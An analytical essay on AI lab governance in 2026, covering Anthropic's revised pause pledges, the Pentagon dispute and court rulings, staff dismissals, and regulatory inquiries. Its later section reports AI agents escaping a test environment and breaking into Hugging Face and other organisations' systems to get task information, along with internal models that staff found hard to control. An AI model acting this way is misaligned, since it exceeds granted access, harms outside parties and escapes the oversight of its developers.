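Anthropic's change in February 2026 attracted more attention because its original promise had been so clear. The introduction to the new policy argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the whole field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said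 that its tests often produced ambiguous results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it doubted one company could achieve the strictest safeguards by itself.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise. According to Time, it would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles Alexander's plan, since only a lab that is ahead has a lead to give up, but Anthropic's own executives decide whether the two conditions are met.

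The new policy is probably a more honest account of what Anthropic would do, which counts in its favour, but it is less useful to everyone else. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a lab that is years ahead loses little by waiting.

The labs had made a stronger promise to governments in Seoul, where they agreed to stop at intolerable risks and made no exception for what competitors did. A lab could reconcile that promise with its later clauses about rivals by defining "intolerable" relative to their models, but then the promise would restrain hardly any lab.

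### Pauses and pacing in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in two months without waiting for a rival to do the same. On 18 August 2026, the day it disclosed its concerns about Astra, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the escape from its isolated training environment.

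OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of its August pause. It released Astra on 3 September. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, put Astra at about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, and Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 8%.

But short pauses are weak evidence against the race argument, because that argument is mainly about long ones. OpenAI stopped to deal with particular problems and could resume afterward. A lab that stops until it can show that a far more capable model is safe doesn't know how long its pause will last.

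Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the two pauses. He wrote that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. By 2026 he favoured slowing down because he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead.

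*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, had dissented two days earlier. If everyone slows down equally, nobody falls behind, so an executive can endorse the plan and give up nothing until there is a deal. This is a good feature in a treaty, but it makes the endorsement poor evidence of how careful a lab is.

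In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning that commercial incentives could make AI more dangerous. He added that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

A week after the essay, Reuters cited three sources in reporting that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its share sale. One person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters did not report that Anthropic had brought a release forward or skipped any tests.

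Releasing a model would not have broken Amodei's word, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. But if Anthropic had released one mainly because of Astra, it would have been responding to the commercial pressure he had just warned about.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it leads would be hard to apply, because its leaders could have called the company the leader or the follower depending on which comparison they chose. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year at the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI, but that Astra was outselling Fable among Ramp's customers.

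In the October prospectus, as Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic ruled out slowing down on its own and warned that it would lose to rivals if it lacked self-improving AI. Anthropic can use this forecast to defend its speed both to readers of Amodei's essays, who understand losing to mean that a less careful lab takes over, and to shareholders, who understand it to mean lost sales. *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Deccan Chronicle on 6 November, covered a report on that speed. The agency considered the findings significant because most details about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies.

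Anthropic did slow down alone to some extent. On 30 November, less than five weeks after the company filed the prospectus, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to give staff time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

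Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might delay the release further if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

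Lifland estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The figures for the waiting periods also assume that developers keep observing them for as long as progress is rapid.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
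| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay did much worse. Lifland's model estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff will presumably have better methods when pretraining starts. But Lifland's estimate leaves out Amodei's stated purpose, which was to improve security. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

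Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption, so the delay may not explain the rise. Still, the shares did not fall, which is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a lab slowing down alone.

### "Not a safe AI company"

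On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power.

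More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Irving and several leaders of campaigns to pause AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, had business interests in AI. The organisers singled out Anthropic because it is the only racing lab that presents itself as a safety company. They were holding it to its own public standard, which doesn't mean they thought its rivals were safer.

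In a separate announcement, summarised in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety made more specific charges. It accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The table sorts the main criticisms by Boltanski and Thévenot's three types. The classification is an interpretation of the critics' words.

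| Criticism | Type | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The six-week delay gains only days (Lifland) | A flaw in the test | A longer delay, or a better estimate |
| Anthropic weakened its pledges (the signatories) | Shift of worth, if competition was the reason | A commitment that holds whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic uses safety to court investors (the signatories) | Shift of worth | Safety decisions that cost it money |
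| Anthropic lobbies for self-serving rules (the signatories) | Shift of worth | Support for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals |
| The industry shouldn't set its own pace (Karpf) | Challenge to the test | A decision by a body the industry doesn't control |

The charge that Anthropic warns about a technology while racing to build it is harder to classify. If its rivals are reckless and would never pause even if it did, Anthropic can do both without hypocrisy. Critics who think it races for money are alleging a shift of worth, while those who think no company should build such a system, however good its motives, are challenging the test. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, seems to be in the second group. Constantin quotes his warning about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

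Amodei addressed several of these charges in his essay of 30 November, though he didn't present it as a reply to the statement. He wrote that by "race to the top" he meant that competition can spread good practices, not that Anthropic should build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

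Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the first race does not make up for the second. He also argued from Amodei's concession that a lab can set an example without being in first place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could drop back somewhat and keep part of its influence.

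Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer Karpf, because they would give the government power to block dangerous training and releases. But until a legislature passes such a law, Anthropic still chooses its own pace.

In the same essay, Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the clauses in the frameworks, this promise has no exception for when rivals keep going. But he didn't name any finding that would change his mind, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the promise required the company to stop.

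## When governments, employees and incidents test the justification

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose, although officials had told it two days earlier how they would respond if it refused. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Both sides said they were defending the public.

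### What Anthropic refused

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms contained both limits throughout, and the Pentagon didn't treat them as a security risk. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

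Judging by their wording, Amodei's reasons appeal to industrial, civic and inspired worth. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and he considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Both are industrial reasons. His civic reason was that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so even lawful uses could undermine democratic values. His inspired reason was that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

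Some of these reasons would last longer than others. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, which Amodei had said that same month democracies might eventually need. But better models would strengthen the civic objection to mass surveillance, because they would make surveillance more thorough. An objection of conscience lasts until the person changes their mind, so it is the hardest for a customer to plan around.

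The government's main argument was also civic. President Trump wrote that decisions about war belonged to the commander-in-chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the people would decide, not "unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued more calmly that a company can criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

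The government's best evidence came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, someone at Anthropic could have decided what the military was allowed to do in the middle of an operation. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its limits, since it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered.

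### Why two civic claims can conflict

Citizens elect a government to decide what the general interest requires, but they also have rights that limit what it may do to them. A minister who appeals to the election and a critic who appeals to those rights can both be sincere.

Suppose an elected town council hires a locksmith to look after public buildings. His contract says he won't open private homes without a judge's warrant. The council learns that the law lets it enter some homes without one and asks him to drop the condition. He refuses because he thinks lawmakers never imagined tools that could open every door on a street within minutes.

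A government can fairly say that nobody elected an AI lab to improve the law. The lab can reply that the public never voted for mass surveillance either, and that it may turn down work. As long as other labs can supply the government, one lab's refusal doesn't stop the government from doing anything. But if the government then forbids all its contractors to buy from that lab, it is punishing the lab for disagreeing.

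Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto would be more convincing if Claude were the only suitable model, but he had told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". AFPI's point about embedded suppliers still has some force, because the Pentagon allowed itself about six months to replace Claude, and a supplier that is hard to replace has power until the replacement is complete.

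Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its own executives chose the two limits and the public had no say, whether for or against government use of autonomous weapons. Congress could settle this by expressly banning or permitting each use, and neither side disputes its authority to do so. Until it does, both sides can still defend their positions, the government on the grounds that it was elected and Anthropic on the grounds that the law has a gap.

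### Two courts and two laws

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national defence and compels it to supply its products. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military business. In March he formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

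| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | The judge struck down the designation and the wider bans | The judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |

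In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In a four-page memo that contained the government's whole rationale, Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin found that political displeasure had distorted a judgement about security, which is a shift of worth in Boltanski and Thévenot's terms.

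The appeal judges in Washington considered motives irrelevant under the other law. Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI incidents, quotes their view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic can't alter a delivered model, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon thought it had paid for (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

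If the ability to retrain a model makes its developer a risk, any lab that disagrees with the Pentagon about a contract could qualify, because every AI company trains new versions of its models. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or face the same label. The government had also conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

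The judges also differed over what Anthropic stood to lose. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had made a civic complaint, that the government was violating its constitutional rights. By describing the harm as financial, the court treated it as a market complaint, which rarely outweighs military needs in wartime.

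On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

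*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not wait for the courts and by September was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. That figure comes from a company suing over its losses, but even a much smaller sum would make the refusal a costly signal, because Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two uses, though it isn't evidence that a company should be the one to set such limits.

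Some employees of competing labs supported Anthropic despite their employers' commercial interests. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Two weeks later, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's employees had shown much more power in November 2023. On the 17th, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. The directors' duty was to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, so on paper their role included interventions like this.

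Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. In their letter, they accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". Both sides appealed to the mission, but the directors thought it might require them to sacrifice the company, while the employees thought it depended on the company.

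The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody can tell how many signed because of the mission, Altman or the shares. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board.

The directors might have kept more support if they had published their evidence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, but by then the new board had been in place for months. A law firm hired by the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI got new directors without anyone publicly testing whether Altman had been candid. The episode also showed that directors with the legal right to remove a chief executive may be unable to do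 so if the staff would rather leave than accept the decision.

### Three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

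*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He is accusing the company of a shift of worth, in which commercial considerations decided what it presented as a question of confidentiality.

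Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared. A lab needs rules about confidential material, including when it works with evaluators. OpenAI's appeal to trust is harder to assess, because this personal kind of trust belongs to domestic worth, and only those who gave it can say whether someone has lost it. The government ended up in a similar position in San Francisco, where Lin found that "trust" was the only reason left that applied to Anthropic in particular.

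Even if OpenAI was right about these three people, the dismissals may make outside evaluation less useful. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator will hear about it 97% of the time. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 40%. The researchers said they feared this effect and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

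EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the underlying dispute as being about how staff may work with outside evaluators. OpenAI could easily resolve part of it by publishing a list of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and by letting someone outside management, such as its foundation's safety committee, read the disputed messages. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing employees with losing their shares if they criticised the company. Former employees won a dispute over these terms in 2024, partly because journalists had obtained the documents, and OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the first report.

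### Staff who doubt that a release can be safe

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

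The employees were judging the models mainly by whether anyone can control them, which is an industrial standard, and they know more about the tests than outsiders do. They also own shares that a long delay could make less valuable, so their warnings go against their financial interests. But "many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and worried people have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. An outside evaluator could survey the technical staff anonymously and publish how many are worried.

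Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing them, and the company could still use them to develop better ones. But the public would bear a risk from models it couldn't use or examine. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown this, since it involved an unreleased model. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

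Six days after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the company needed time for its safeguards to catch up, which was close to what the worried employees had said. The timing doesn't show that they persuaded him, because planning such a pause probably takes longer than six days, and some of them may have been arguing for it internally for months.

### AI agents that broke into other organisations

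In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The site's list of incidents and disputes involving OpenAI's agents also includes access to a Medicare portal and a lawsuit concerning Hugging Face.

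OpenAI said the break-in happened because it had underestimated its model, and it added the missing monitoring. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. OpenAI's explanation suited people who wanted to know how to prevent another escape, but government officials had other questions.

| Authority | Main question | Evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Did the company mislead or unfairly harm consumers? | Statements to customers, internal documents, testimony | An order governing the company's conduct |
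| California | Did the company follow its published framework and report what the law requires? | The framework and confidential reports | A civil penalty |
| European Commission | Did the company manage systemic risks as the AI Act requires? | Replies to official requests, evaluations of models | Fines and limits on sale |

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

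The FTC can act against deceptive practices, but it has no general power to decide how safe an AI model should be. It treats a statement about safety much as it would a claim about a car's fuel consumption. Investigators ask what a reasonable customer would take the statement to mean, whether it was true, whether it was likely to affect the customer's decision, and whether the company had a reasonable basis for it at the time. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

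In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

If a lab tells business customers that its staff monitor every agent during testing, and its logs show unmonitored tests, the statement was false even if whoever wrote it believed it. "We take safety seriously" is much safer for the lab because no log could disprove it. OpenAI's admission that it had not monitored the model would matter to the FTC if the company had told customers otherwise.

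The FTC's method subjects safety statements to a test with legal consequences, but only for whether a buyer got what the seller described. A hospital that an escaped agent breaks into may never have bought anything from the lab or read its website. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but these are defined by harm to consumers, which must be substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits. A lab that makes fewer specific claims also has less to defend, so the inquiry could lead companies to say less.

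Anthropic has a further reason to be wary, because the FTC belongs to the same federal government that Lin found had retaliated against it. Using a consumer inquiry to punish a political opponent would be another shift of worth. The subpoena to OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon, makes retaliation seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The questions officials asked each company would be better evidence of their motives.

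California's approach depends much more on what the companies wrote, because its disclosure law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. That would let the state challenge a company that promised to monitor its tests and didn't, even if no customer had read the promise. But incident reports to the state are confidential, so the public may never learn what the companies told California about the break-ins.

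The European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests in Dublin, as Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These are largely industrial matters, but Virkkunen gave a civic reason for the requests, saying that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control" and that companies must follow the law.

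*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Some argue that a research exemption covers this type of testing. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model once it is on the market but little power over a more dangerous one still in the laboratory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

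### Better tests, new deciders and power

| Dispute | Reason offered | Who rejected it, and why | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Claude is unreliable for weapons, and surveillance law is out of date | The government: elected officials should decide | The Pentagon prepared to move classified work off Claude, and the courts disagreed |
| Altman's dismissal | He was not candid with the board | Employees: the board was harming the mission | He returned under a new board |
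| Dismissal of three researchers | They broke rules on sensitive information | The researchers: corporate interests came before safety | They lost their jobs |
| Strongest internal models | Safeguards can make a release safe | Some employees: the models are hard to control | Anthropic paused general releases, though perhaps not because of them |
| Agent break-ins | The company underestimated its model | Regulators: the companies may have broken the law | OpenAI added monitoring, and officials began inquiries |

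The break-ins led most clearly to a better test. Nobody defended the agents' behaviour, so OpenAI, METR and outside critics could all agree on what had failed and work on fixing it. The Pentagon and Anthropic also agreed on some facts, including that Claude had performed well, but they disagreed about which of them should set the limits on surveillance, and further testing of the model could not have settled that.

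OpenAI's employees did get a new board in 2023, but only by threatening to leave. The outcome of such a dispute depends largely on whether each side can manage without the other. OpenAI could replace three researchers but not 700 employees. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had to give way, because the Pentagon could buy from other labs and Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's business. Employees who doubt that the strongest models can be released safely would therefore have much more influence if they acted together.

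Lin's ruling is the clearest case in which an independent body examined a powerful party's reasons and rejected them. She could examine them because the law obliged the government to hand over its records, including Michael's memo. Nobody has yet given OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the researchers the same scrutiny. The Commission could examine the break-ins this way because it can demand documents from both labs.
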